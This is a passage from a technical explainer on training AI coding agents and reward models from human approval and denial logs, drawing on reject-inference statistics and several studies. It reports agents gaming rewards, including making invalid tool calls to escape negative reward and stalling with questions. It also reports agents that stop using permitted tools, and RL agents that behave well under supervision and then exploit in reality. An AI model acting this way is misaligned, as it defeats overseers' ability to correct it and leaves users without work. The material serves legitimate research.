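A zero in the outcome column often means only that nobody has reported harm. A colleague will notice a missing table within hours, but a leaked password may cause no trouble until someone uses it months later. Some harm is found only if someone looks for it. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people. Users had accepted all of this code, so an ordinary approval log would probably have recorded the edits as harmless.

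The people or systems that look for harm may also see only part of the activity. For example, Anthropic's comparison of harm under manual approval and auto mode could not include harm in sessions that its safety systems hadn't flagged, or in accounts whose holders hadn't agreed to this use of their data.

For each type of action, the developer should write down who would discover the harm, how they would report it, and how long that usually takes. Until that time has passed, the developer should treat the outcome of an action with no reported harm as unknown. Otherwise the newest rows will look safest only because there has been less time to report harm from them.

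Small gaps in reporting can change a decision. The invented log is assumed to record every harm. If the company had noticed only four in five harms among the approved type B actions, the true number would be 45 instead of the recorded 36, and the harm rate would be 5.0% instead of 4.0%. That is above the break-even point of 4.8%, so the approved actions alone would lose money on average.

### 5. Tabulate approval rates by type and by reviewer

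Once the rows are right, the developer can check overlap by counting approvals for each type of request:

| Type | Requests | Approved | Approval probability | Weight of each approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine installs | 8,000 | 7,800 | 97.5% | 1.03 |
| B: changes to shared resources | 1,500 | 900 | 60% | 1.67 |
| C: sending data outside | 500 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

The last column is 1 divided by the approval probability. This is the number of requests each approved request must represent for the approved requests to stand in for all requests. For example, each approved type B request represents itself and two-thirds of a denied one.

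Large weights make an estimate less precise, because a few requests then dominate it. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted data. With w for the weight of each approved request, it is:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For types A and B, the weights add up to 9,500 and their squares to about 10,705, so the effective sample size is 9,500² / 10,705, or about 8,431. That is close to the actual 8,700 approvals, but it leaves out type C, which has no approved requests to weight. You can see that requests are missing from the sum of the weights, which is 9,500 when the log has 10,000 requests.

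Now suppose that reviewers had approved 10 of the 500 type C requests. Each would have a weight of 50. The weights would add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 35,705, so the effective sample size would fall by two-thirds, to about 2,801, even though the log would contain more information. It would fall because the calculation would now cover type C requests, which it previously left out.

Overlap therefore has to be checked separately for each action type. Within a type, all approvals here have the same weight, so the effective sample size is the number of approvals: 7,800 for A, 900 for B and 10 for C. If one of those 10 type C actions had caused harm, a 95% confidence interval for the harm rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%. That range is too wide to base a decision on, even though the whole log has thousands of rows.

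A zero in the table is also stronger evidence of a real gap when the request type is common. With no approvals in 500 comparable requests, the approval probability is very likely below 0.6%, but with none in five, it could be as high as 45%. Very fine categories produce many zeros by chance, because 20 yes-or-no features define more than a million kinds of request, while very broad categories can hide real gaps. A sensible compromise is to group requests by the distinctions reviewers themselves make, such as whether the action is reversible and who else uses the resource.

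The next step is to split the same table by reviewer. The 60% for type B might come from two reviewers who each approve 60%, or from one who approves 80% and another who approves 40%. A gap like this is evidence that the reviewers judge differently only if they receive similar requests. If the reviewer who approves 40% handles all the commands sent during customer demonstrations, the requests may explain the gap.

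### What the log can and cannot confirm

These counts can establish overlap for the recorded features but not ignorable selection, because the denied requests have no outcomes to compare. A high effective sample size can't establish it either, since all 900 type B approvals count in full even though they understate the true harm rate by more than ten percentage points.

The log can sometimes provide evidence against ignorable selection. Suppose the company assigns type B requests at random to two reviewers, 750 each. One approves 600, of which 30 cause harm (5%), and the other approves 300, of which 6 cause harm (2%). If neither reviewer's approvals were related to the outcome within type B, the two harm rates should be about equal. A difference this large suggests that at least one reviewer used information missing from the log. Equal rates wouldn't prove that selection was ignorable, because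 two reviewers who both know the demonstration schedule would deny the same requests.

### Fields to record from now on

Developers can't recover most hidden reviewer information afterwards, but they can record more of it in future. Five additions would help most:

- Reviewer identity. A code that stays the same for each person is enough to compare approval rates. In sessions where an agent works under an organisation's shared account, the ordinary user fields may not identify anyone.
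- What the reviewer saw. This means the full request as it appeared on the screen, including any summary or warning. Even when an administrator turns on the recording of tool details, Claude Code's result records cut long input values at 512 characters.
- Reason for denial. The menu of reasons suggested earlier should leave room for a note, which would have put Tuesday's demonstration in the log.
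- Position in the session. The useful number is how many prompts the person had already answered, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later on. Claude Code's own event counter is a poor substitute because it can restart when a user resumes a session.
- How the request was routed. The log should name the rule, script, classifier or person that decided, along with the permission mode and software version.

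Rerunning a denied action later would take more than this, including a copy of the files and data it was about to change.

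## Training agents and reward models on approvals and denials

Once the rows are correct, the developer must decide how to use the denied ones in training. The usual choices are to train on the approve or deny decision, to drop the denied rows and train on outcomes, or to count each denial as a harm. Each produces a model that estimates a different quantity, and none estimates the harm rate among all proposed actions.

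### What a model learns from each coding

Given enough examples, a classifier's prediction for features x approaches the average label of the examples with those features. You can therefore work out what a model will learn by averaging the labels. With p for the approval probability:

- If approvals count as 1 and denials as 0, the average label is p.
- If the developer keeps only the approved rows and uses their outcomes, it is E[Y | x, D = 1].
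- If the developer also keeps the denied rows and labels them harmful, it is 1 − p + p × E[Y | x, D = 1]. The denied rows contribute 1 − p, and the approved rows contribute their own harms.

For the invented log, this gives:

| Type | Approval probability | Harm rate, approved rows only | Harm rate, denials counted as harm | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine installs | 97.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.54% |
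| B: changes to shared resources | 60% | 4.0% | 42.4% | 14.4% |
| C: sending data outside | 0% | no data | 100% | 10% |

A gate trained on the approved rows would allow types A and B, because the risk of each appears to be below the break-even rate of 4.8%. It has no data on type C but will still return an estimate for it. If that estimate is close to 0.86%, the average for approved requests, the gate will also allow type C and lose another 550 units.

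Counting denials as harm gives the highest harm rate the log allows, because it assumes every denied action would have done damage. In this example it leads to the right decision for all three types, which is to allow A and block B and C. But that depends on how rarely the reviewers denied installs. If they had denied 343 of the 8,000 instead of 200, the learned rate for type A would have passed 4.8%, and the gate would have blocked every install even if all the denied ones were harmless. Counting denials as harm also makes type C look far worse than type B, although type B is more dangerous.

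Counting every denial as harm does the most damage where people deny actions for reasons other than danger, as developers often do. If the log records reasons, whoever trains the model can count only the denials marked "dangerous" as harm and treat the outcomes of the rest as missing.

### Reward models

A reward model trained on the same labels will have the same errors, and the agent then learns to raise the reward model's score. If the training label is 1 for actions that were approved and harmless, and 0 for everything else, the model will learn p × (1 − E[Y | x, D = 1]), which is 97.0% for type A, 57.6% for type B and zero for type C. This score mixes how often reviewers approve an action with how safe the approved ones were.

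*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of product in chatbot logs, where the label is whether a user copied an answer. Users copy an answer only if they like it and also bother to copy it. They often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy replies in casual conversation, however much they like them. A model that treats uncopied answers as bad will therefore learn to rate conversational replies as bad.

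The researchers train two models together, one to predict whether the user liked the answer and one to predict whether the user would act on it. The models estimate the probability that the user liked each uncopied answer. The researchers prove that the result is unbiased if those estimates are correct, but a copy rate alone can't confirm them. A 30% copy rate could mean that users liked half the answers and copied 60% of those, or liked 60% and copied half of those. An approval log is easier in one respect, because D shows exactly which rows lack an outcome.

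### Preference training with single or paired labels

Developers can also train the agent directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The older methods need pairs of responses to the same situation, with one preferred to the other. These methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers a to b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the agent to such pairs.

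Suppose each pair consists of one approved and one denied action, and reviewers judge the two independently. The odds that a is the approved one are then

[p(a) / (1 − p(a))] ÷ [p(b) / (1 − p(b))]

so the reward that best fits the pairs is the logarithm of the odds of approval. Those odds are 39 to 1 for type A, 1.5 to 1 for type B and zero for type C. Training on these pairs therefore ranks type C last, though type B does more harm, and adding pairs only makes the ranking firmer.

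Real pairs are also scarce, because the log contains two actions for the same situation mainly when an agent tried something else after a denial. Some software loses even these pairs. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that their log format keeps only the accepted path when an agent retries or searches among several options. Preference training needs the rejected branches as negative examples, but they can't be recovered from such a log.

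Approvals and denials fit more naturally with methods that use single labels. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on responses marked desirable or undesirable. Splitting each preference pair into two single examples worked as well as DPO or better for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The method also matched DPO on very unbalanced data, with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. These tests measured response quality and did not include actions with missing outcomes.

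The formula shows what the method would do with an approval log. Let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to propose the action than it was before training, and z a reference level. As *SLIME* (2026) writes it out, the loss is:

- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a desirable example
- λ_U × σ(β(r − z)) for an undesirable one

The two λs are weights, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. If reviewers approve an action with probability p, its average loss is

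p × λ_D + [(1 − p) × λ_U − p × λ_D] × σ(β(r − z))

With z held fixed, training makes an action more likely when the term in square brackets is negative and less likely when it is positive. With equal weights, the sign changes at an approval rate of 50%. The agent would learn to propose more type B actions, because reviewers approved 60% of them.

Training on outcomes instead of decisions, with weights of 1 for harmless and 20 for harmful actions, moves the dividing line to a harm rate of 1/21 (about 4.8%), the company's break-even point. But type B's harm rate in the approved rows is 4.0%, just under that line, so the agent would still learn to propose more type B actions. The weights account for the severity of harm but not for the missing outcomes of denied actions.

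### Policy-Verified Self-Training

Dropping the denials also has a drawback, because the agent then gets no examples of what to avoid. When GitHub trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, it found that fine-tuning on good edits couldn't explicitly teach the model what makes an edit bad.

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, measured how much denials can add. The agent, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-8B, worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each setting and used an existing compiler to turn it into rules. One rule denies a payment if the user never named the recipient and the recipient doesn't appear in the account's history. The agent produced 2,351 training runs, some under attack and some not. A checker then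 replayed the runs and marked every call the rules would have denied.

Yu first fine-tuned the agent on 158 runs that completed the task without a denied call, then trained it with DPO on pairs of runs from the same task. Each pair had one compliant success and one rejected run. In the main version, the rejected run contained a violation and ended right after the first denied call. The control versions used the same compliant successes but chose the rejected runs differently.

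| Rejected runs in the second stage | Violating runs | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| First stage only | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Runs with a denied call | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

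These results are for held-out tasks under attack, with the checker switched off while the agent worked. A violating run has at least one call that the rules would deny. The agent learned nothing about the rules from failures without a violation. In the next two versions, slightly more than half of the rejected runs happened to contain a violation, and the results for those versions fall in between. This is good evidence that the denials themselves caused the difference. But the same checker chose the training examples and scored the results, so the 10.3% measures agreement with these rules rather than safety in general.

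The agent also learned to avoid some tools even when the rules permitted their use. Permitted uses of the payment tool fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Some of this drop is welcome, because the rules permit even payments requested by an attacker if the payee is already in the account's history. The drop in success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something is harder to excuse. Success fell from 9 of 14 runs (64.3%) to none, though these runs covered only two held-out tasks, each tried with seven attacks. Overall success on such tasks across the three settings barely changed, because an improvement on office tasks offset the loss on travel.

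Yu explains this with a coverage condition. An agent can learn when a tool is allowed only if the training data contains the tool in both permitted and forbidden contexts. If the tool appears only in rejected runs, avoiding it altogether fits the data as well as learning the rule. The payment tool had no permitted use in the compliant runs. File creation, which no rule restricted, had 81 legitimate uses, and the agent kept using it about as often as before.

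The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The pool of runs included 25 legitimate uses of the tool for creating calendar events, but the agent still stopped using it on the held-out travel tasks. Yu then limited each tool's rejected examples to twice its number of legitimate uses. This raised overall task completion to 43.9%, with violations in 11.0% of runs, but the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that required a change.

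The agent did learn some distinctions. Yu built 41 situations where it could use the same tool on a permitted or a forbidden target. Before training, it made the forbidden call in 56.1% of them and the permitted call in 19.5%. After training, it never made the forbidden call and made the permitted one in 24.4%. Those permitted calls were all payments or emails. The trained agent never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, whether permitted or not.

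On another benchmark, which simulates airline customer service, preference training on the same kind of labels produced an agent that made no changes in any of 60 conversations. It broke no rules and still passed 31.7% of the tests, versus 21.7% for the untrained model. An agent that has stopped acting can therefore look both safer and more successful, so a developer should also count how often it uses each tool legitimately.

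The coverage condition is closely related to overlap. Reviewers denied all 500 type C requests in the invented log, so an agent trained on these denials would learn never to send data outside the company. That would prevent 50 harmful actions and 450 harmless ones, and the agent could not learn from the log which were which.

Some of the denials were wrong. When a travel user asked the agent to "add an event", a rule denied the call because its list of request words included "schedule" and "update" but not "add". Another rule denied a payment because the account number was printed in the bill and the user hadn't typed it. Of the 570 training runs that completed their task, 71 contained a call that the rules would deny, and in 26 of those the denied call made the change the user had asked for. Yu recommends looking for such cases before training by replaying the untrained agent's successful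 runs through the checker.

That check is possible only because the denied calls had run. The checker was off when the agent produced the 2,351 runs, and its denials came from a later replay, so Yu could see that 26 refused runs had done what the user wanted. An approval log doesn't reveal a human reviewer's mistakes in this way. The checker also uses only the recorded conversation, whereas Tuesday's reviewer knew about a demonstration that the log left out. Human denials will therefore probably be harder to learn from than these results suggest, and their errors harder to find.

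### Learning while an overseer blocks actions

Yu's study used training data that were fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, an agent keeps trying actions, and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely. If an overseer blocks some of the agent's actions during training, the agent may learn from the blocks too.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used the simplest scheme. A person watched an agent learn to play an Atari game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. The researchers chose catastrophes that were easy to recognise and could be averted at the last moment, such as hitting one's own defences in Space Invaders. When blocks are this reliable, it is reasonable to treat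 a blocked action as harmful.

The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but not in Road Runner. There the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, and the classifier was supposed to block those deaths. After 16 million frames, the agent got around an early version by waiting at the top right of the screen, where the classifier failed to detect the danger. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame. An agent without oversight died at a rate of 0.005 per frame.

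Labelling was quick only because the untrained agent made so many mistakes. In Pong, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and labelling 120 catastrophes took about four hours. An agent that avoided most catastrophes would have produced about one in 100,000 observations, and the same number of labels would have taken 110 days. Approval logs likewise become less informative as agents improve.

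*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two later approaches in robotics. RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes over. HIL-SERL stores what the person did next and trains on it, which provides a real outcome for the replacement action but not for the action the person prevented.

### Why some agents avoid the block and others ignore it

Blocks can change what an agent learns to do even when the reward is correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from these interruptions will stay indoors, even though its owner wanted the boxes fetched.

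Whether the robot learns this depends on the update rule. Many reinforcement learning methods keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After every step, the agent moves the entry for the action that ran towards a target:

target = reward now + γ × value of the next situation

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The methods differ in how they value the next situation.

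Suppose an agent can choose to work next in either the shared staging database or a private copy. In staging, its best action would earn a reward of 10, but an overseer nearly always replaces that action with doing nothing, which earns 0. In the private copy, its best action earns 6 and nobody interferes.

1. Q-learning values the next situation by the best action in the table, whether or not the overseer would let it run. Staging is therefore worth 10, and the agent keeps going there and keeps getting blocked. It ignores the overseer.
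2. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually ran next. In staging this is usually "do nothing", so staging is worth close to 0 and the agent chooses the private copy. It avoids situations where it expects a block.
3. A modified Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer replaced that action in reality. Staging is worth 10 again, and the agent ignores the overseer. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa.
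4. Evolution strategies have no such table. They try many variants of the agent and keep those with the highest total reward. Any change that raises the total survives, including one that makes the overseer less likely to step in. The agent learns to anticipate the overseer.

The first and third rules work only if the blocked action sometimes runs. If reviewers always deny it, its entry never changes. The agent then keeps the developer's initial value instead of learning that the action is worth 10, even though Q-learning can ignore the fact of a block. Orseau and Armstrong therefore require a chance, however small, that an interruption won't take effect, which is the overlap condition again.

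*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tests all four rules in a small invented world. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks how it would behave in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

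| Method | Where it works | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Reality | Would exploit in simulation, so the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits where nobody intervenes | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Would behave well in simulation, then exploits in reality | 3 |

Each method reached the same result in all 100 training runs. None learned to work honestly in reality, which would have earned a reward of 2. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the two agents with the lowest reward may be the best to have, because the supervisor can see what they are trying to do and correct the reward. In another test, the methods that ignored interference left their off switch alone, but for the same reason they also walked into a bottle of whisky that made their later moves erratic.

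The contents of the log matter as much as the learning rule. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would also learn to account for some interventions if the log recorded the agent's proposed action as the one taken and treated the override as part of the environment's response. The log format of Lyngkhoi and colleagues comes close to this because it stores a human correction as an ordinary observation.

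Language-model agents probably behave most like the evolution strategies in this respect. Developers often reward them for the result of a whole run and apply that reward to the text the model wrote. Any denial is just another message in the run. Training then favours whatever wording or route leads to a good result, including one that makes a reviewer less likely to object. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a better policy can easily be made to ignore interruptions.

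### Products trained on accept and reject signals

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two kinds of model on its users' responses. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes the simpler one, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In the paper's simplified account, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

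The decision is a sensible target here because the aim is to show suggestions that people want, and a rejected suggestion is little more than a distraction. The same reward would be a poor choice for actions that can do damage. Reviewers approve 60% of type B requests, far above the 25% threshold, so the agent would keep proposing them regardless of the consequences.

A rejection in such data may also be weak evidence that the user disliked the suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that records a rejection whenever the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. The user may still have been reading the suggestion or may have been away from the desk.

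An agent can learn to exploit the way developers handle missing results. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded training examples in which Cursor's coding agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

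Discarding denied requests while the agent is still learning could create a similar loophole. An agent that expects to fail at a task could propose something the reviewer is sure to deny, and the failure would disappear from the training data. Orseau and Armstrong also warn, in a footnote, that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

Composer also learned to exploit the opposite loophole. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. The agents in Yu's study that stopped using restricted tools had learned much the same strategy.

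An agent that stops proposing an action may not start again. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested whether language models would switch away from a familiar action after it failed. When the researchers made such switching rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning made it even rarer.

### How much a denied proposal should cost the agent

A denied action does no damage, but it uses the reviewer's time and delays the work. Suppose the company keeps its reviewers and trains the agent on the company's own scale. An approved action earns 1 if harmless and −20 if harmful, a denied one earns −c, and proposing nothing earns 0. With these reviewers, approved type B actions averaged 0.16 units, so a type B proposal earns 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × c on average, which is positive when c is below 0.24.

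If the developer counts denials as harm and sets c to 20, a type B proposal earns about −7.9. The agent will stop making such proposals, and the company will lose the 144 units that the approved ones brought in. If c is zero, the agent has no reason to stop proposing type C actions, which reviewers deny every time. The best value for c is what the company actually loses in time and delay when a proposal is denied. If that loss is more than 0.24 units, the agent should stop proposing type B actions.

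The coding that gave the best gate in the first table would therefore train the agent badly. The gate is meant to replace the reviewers, so it needs the harm rate among all requests. The agent works with the reviewers still in place, who catch most of the harmful type B actions it proposes. If the company later removes the reviewers and approves everything, those actions will run too, and an agent trained with a small c will not have learned to avoid proposing them.

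## Estimating the outcomes of denied actions

A gate that replaces the reviewers will receive the requests they used to deny, so the company needs to know how harmful those would have been. Write q for the harm rate among denied requests of one type. Reviewers approved 60% of type B requests, and 4% of those did harm, so the harm rate for the whole type is

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × q

Approving every type B request is worthwhile only if this is below the break-even rate of 4.8%, which requires q to be below 5.9%. In the invented example q is 30%, but it can't be determined from the log. Reject inference is a collection of methods for estimating q. Each method substitutes an assumption for the missing outcomes, so choosing a method mostly means deciding which assumption is plausible for these reviewers.

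All the methods need features that mean the same thing in approved and denied rows. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes a case where a feature's meaning differs, in the public files of LendingClub, an American online lender. The files give the amount the applicant asked for in rejected applications, but for issued loans they may give a smaller amount that the lender agreed to. An approval log would have the same fault if it stored approved commands as they ran and denied commands as the agent proposed them.

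### Reweighting the approved requests

Reweighting uses approved requests to represent similar denied ones. Crook and Banasik, in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, call it perhaps the most frequently used form of reject inference. The analyst gives each approved request the weight described earlier, 1 divided by its approval probability, then calculates the harm rate or trains the gate on the weighted requests.

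With these weights, the 39 harms of type A count as 40 and the 36 harms of type B count as 60. That makes 100 harms in 9,500 requests, or 1.05%. The true figure for these two types is 259 harms, or 2.73%.

The weights corrected one error, the shortage of type B requests among the approvals. Restoring their share raised the estimate from 0.86% to 1.05%. But within type B, reweighting only gives more weight to approved requests, so it sets q to 4%.

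Reweighting assumes ignorable selection and overlap. Crook and Banasik explain how lenders unknowingly violate the first assumption. If an old scorecard rejected people partly on a variable that the new one omits, accepted and rejected applicants with the same remaining features will differ in how well they repay. Tuesday's demonstration is such a variable.

Weak overlap makes the estimate unstable even when selection is ignorable. The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* accepted 63.4% of applications from existing customers but only 6.5% of those from new ones. One accepted applicant had a weight of 307, and the 4,000 accepted applicants had an effective sample size of only 342. Excluding new customers would greatly improve the weights, but the bank knows least about those customers.

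### Labelling denials with a model of the approvals

Extrapolation uses the denied requests more visibly. The analyst trains a harm model on the approved requests, uses it to predict the outcome of each denied request, and then trains a second model on all the requests.

For type B, the first model predicts a harm rate of 4%, so the 600 denied requests are assigned 24 harms. Adding the 36 harms observed among the 900 approved requests gives 60 harms in 1,500 requests, which is again 4%. The second model therefore reproduces the first model's estimate, including any error for the denied requests, because every filled-in outcome is calculated from the approved outcomes and the denied request's features. Those features show how common each kind of request is, but not what the denied requests would have done.

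The procedure also makes the estimate look more certain. The 95% confidence interval for type B shrinks from 2.7–5.3% to 3.0–5.0%, as if the company had observed 600 more outcomes. A correct calculation should usually make the estimate look less certain. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker estimated a scorecard for all of the German bank's existing customers, assuming ignorable selection. The coefficients were identical to those from accepted customers alone, but their standard errors were up to 1.87 times as large. Three of the nine coefficients that had been statistically significant no longer were.

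Some versions compare each prediction with a cut-off and label the request harmful or harmless. This makes the type B estimate worse. The 4% prediction is below the 4.8% cut-off, so all 600 denied requests are labelled harmless, and the estimated rate falls to 36 in 1,500, or 2.4%.

Parcelling replaces the model's estimate of harm among denied requests with a more pessimistic one. The analyst sorts denied requests into bands by predicted risk, assumes that those in each band are harmful more often than approved requests with the same prediction, and randomly labels enough of them harmful to match the assumed rate. If denied type B requests are harmful twice as often as approved ones (a multiplier of 2), q is 8% and the rate for the whole type is 5.6%, so the gate should block type B. The gate should start blocking at a multiplier of about 1.5. The true multiplier is 7.5, but the analyst needs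 a source other than the log to estimate it.

Self-training repeats the labelling in rounds. In each round, the model labels only the denied cases it is most confident about, adds them to the training data, and retrains. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, point out that early mistakes spread because each round trains on labels from the last. To limit this, their method discards the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, because their labels would be unreliable, and those who look most like accepted ones, because their labels would add little. A simple model then assigns the labels, and a more powerful one trains on them. The method also adds proportionally more defaults than repayments, on the assumption that a lender's rejected applicants are riskier than its accepted ones. If the request type were the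 only information available, ordinary self-training would eventually label all 600 denied type B requests harmless.

In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens develop a related method for hospital records that list untested patients as healthy. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in missing values and refitting the model. Applied to an approval log, it would work like this:

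1. Train a harm model on the approved requests and a separate model of the approval probability.
2. Fill in each denied outcome with the harm model's prediction.
3. Refit the harm model so that it matches the filled-in outcomes and also the harms on record. The predicted chance of a recorded harm is the chance of harm multiplied by the approval probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing.

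For type B, this settles at 7.5%. The gate would correctly block the type, but only because the formula counts each observed harm twice. The double counting doesn't matter for Chang and Wiens, who want to rank patients rather than estimate probabilities. Applying it to the approved rows alone gives 7.7%, so including the denied rows made type B look slightly safer. Lowering the estimate this way suits a hospital where patients go untested for reasons unrelated to their illness, but it is wrong for an approval log, where a denial is often a sign of danger.

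Chang and Wiens tested the method with simulated decisions about which patients to test. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. On real records of 5,301 patients, some of whom developed sepsis, the method scored 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model that had every patient's true label. On artificial data, a model trained only on the tested patients did better (0.815 against 0.787). The method assumes ignorable selection and can't learn about patients whom doctors never test.

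### Selection models

Heckman's selection model is meant to estimate the effect of hidden reviewer information instead of assuming there is none. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes, the reviewer approves a request if its approval score is high enough, and the action does harm if its harm score is high enough. Each score has a part that the recorded features predict and a random part for everything else. The two random parts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If reviewers notice unrecorded dangers, ρ is negative, because those dangers lower the approval score and raise the harm score.

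ρ is hard to estimate. Type B has an approval rate of 60% and a harm rate of 4% among approvals. Correlations of zero and about −0.65 fit these rates equally well, but zero implies an overall harm rate of 4%, while −0.65 implies the true rate of 14.4%. To choose between them, the analyst needs a variable that affects the chance of approval but not the danger, such as random assignment to a strict or lenient reviewer. Otherwise, the estimate of ρ depends on the assumed normal distribution, an assumption with no good justification.

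### Tests with known outcomes

Testing these methods properly requires knowing how rejected applicants would have repaid. Crook and Banasik had data from a lender that gave credit to almost everyone who applied during a period in 1997 and recorded whom it would normally have rejected. They could hide the outcomes of those it would normally have rejected, apply a method, and check the result on everyone who received credit.

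Training a model on all applicants instead of only accepted ones raised its AUC from 0.782 to 0.784, so there was almost nothing to gain from knowing the rejected applicants' outcomes. Reweighting lowered the accepted-only model's AUC to 0.777. In a simulation of a much stricter lender that accepted only the safest fifth of applicants, the accepted-only model still had an AUC of 0.782, but reweighting reduced it to 0.737. A model trained on all applicants reached 0.805. Extrapolation barely changed how many applicants the model classified correctly, and the researchers called it "both useless and harmless".

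Knowing the overall default rate helped more. With the strict lender, the model trained only on accepted applicants classified 70.2% of applicants correctly. Using the true default rate to set its cut-off raised this to 72.6%, close to the 73.5% for a model trained on all applicants. Crook and Banasik conclude that a good estimate of the default rate helps more than adjusting many of the model's coefficients.

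Their doubts apply most directly to automatic decisions. The lender's scorecard had made the decisions without human overrides, and the researchers had almost all of the variables it could have used. With little hidden information, there was little bias to correct. An approval log with human reviewers may have much more bias, but reweighting and extrapolation don't correct bias from hidden information.

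*Fighting Sampling Bias*, a later study by Kozodoi and others, used 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications for small loans in Spain. The lender, Monedo, had also granted 1,967 loans at random, without regard to the applicants' scores. Of these, 66% went bad, 1.7 times the 39% among normally accepted loans. The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on the random loans:

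| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among the safest 20–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Selection model with two joint equations | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Label by a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| The researchers' own self-training | 0.817 | 22.1% |

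Most of the methods did about as well as ignoring the rejected applicants, and two did much worse. The self-training method did modestly better, though its designers also ran the comparison. Its success is consistent with the type B calculation. With 2,409 features, many different models can fit the accepted loans, and the rejected applications can help the method extrapolate more sensibly. The method also relied on an assumption from outside the accepted loans, that rejected applicants default more often, which was correct here.

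Monedo's decisions were automatic too, so the researchers used simulations to study hidden information. The Heckman model began to outperform self-training once more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions had been overridden because of hidden information (25% in the paper's discussion). For an approval log, the comparable figure is the share of decisions that depend on unrecorded information, which may be tiny for installs and large for changes to shared resources.

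Correcting the evaluation of a model helped much more than correcting its training. Estimates of AUC based only on accepted loans were typically wrong by 0.123. The alternative method uses an existing scorecard to give each rejected applicant a default probability, draws a random outcome from it, tests the model on all applicants, and averages the results over many draws. This reduced the typical error to 0.011. In a simulation with average loans of $375, self-training added $2.97 of profit per loan, and using the better evaluation to decide how many people to accept added $29.27. These aren't Monedo's actual profits, because the simulation assumed that half of each defaulted loan was lost and took its loan sizes and interest rates from American statistics. The better evaluation depends on the old scorecard being roughly right about rejected applicants. For type B, a scorecard trained on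 approvals would supply the same 4% as before.

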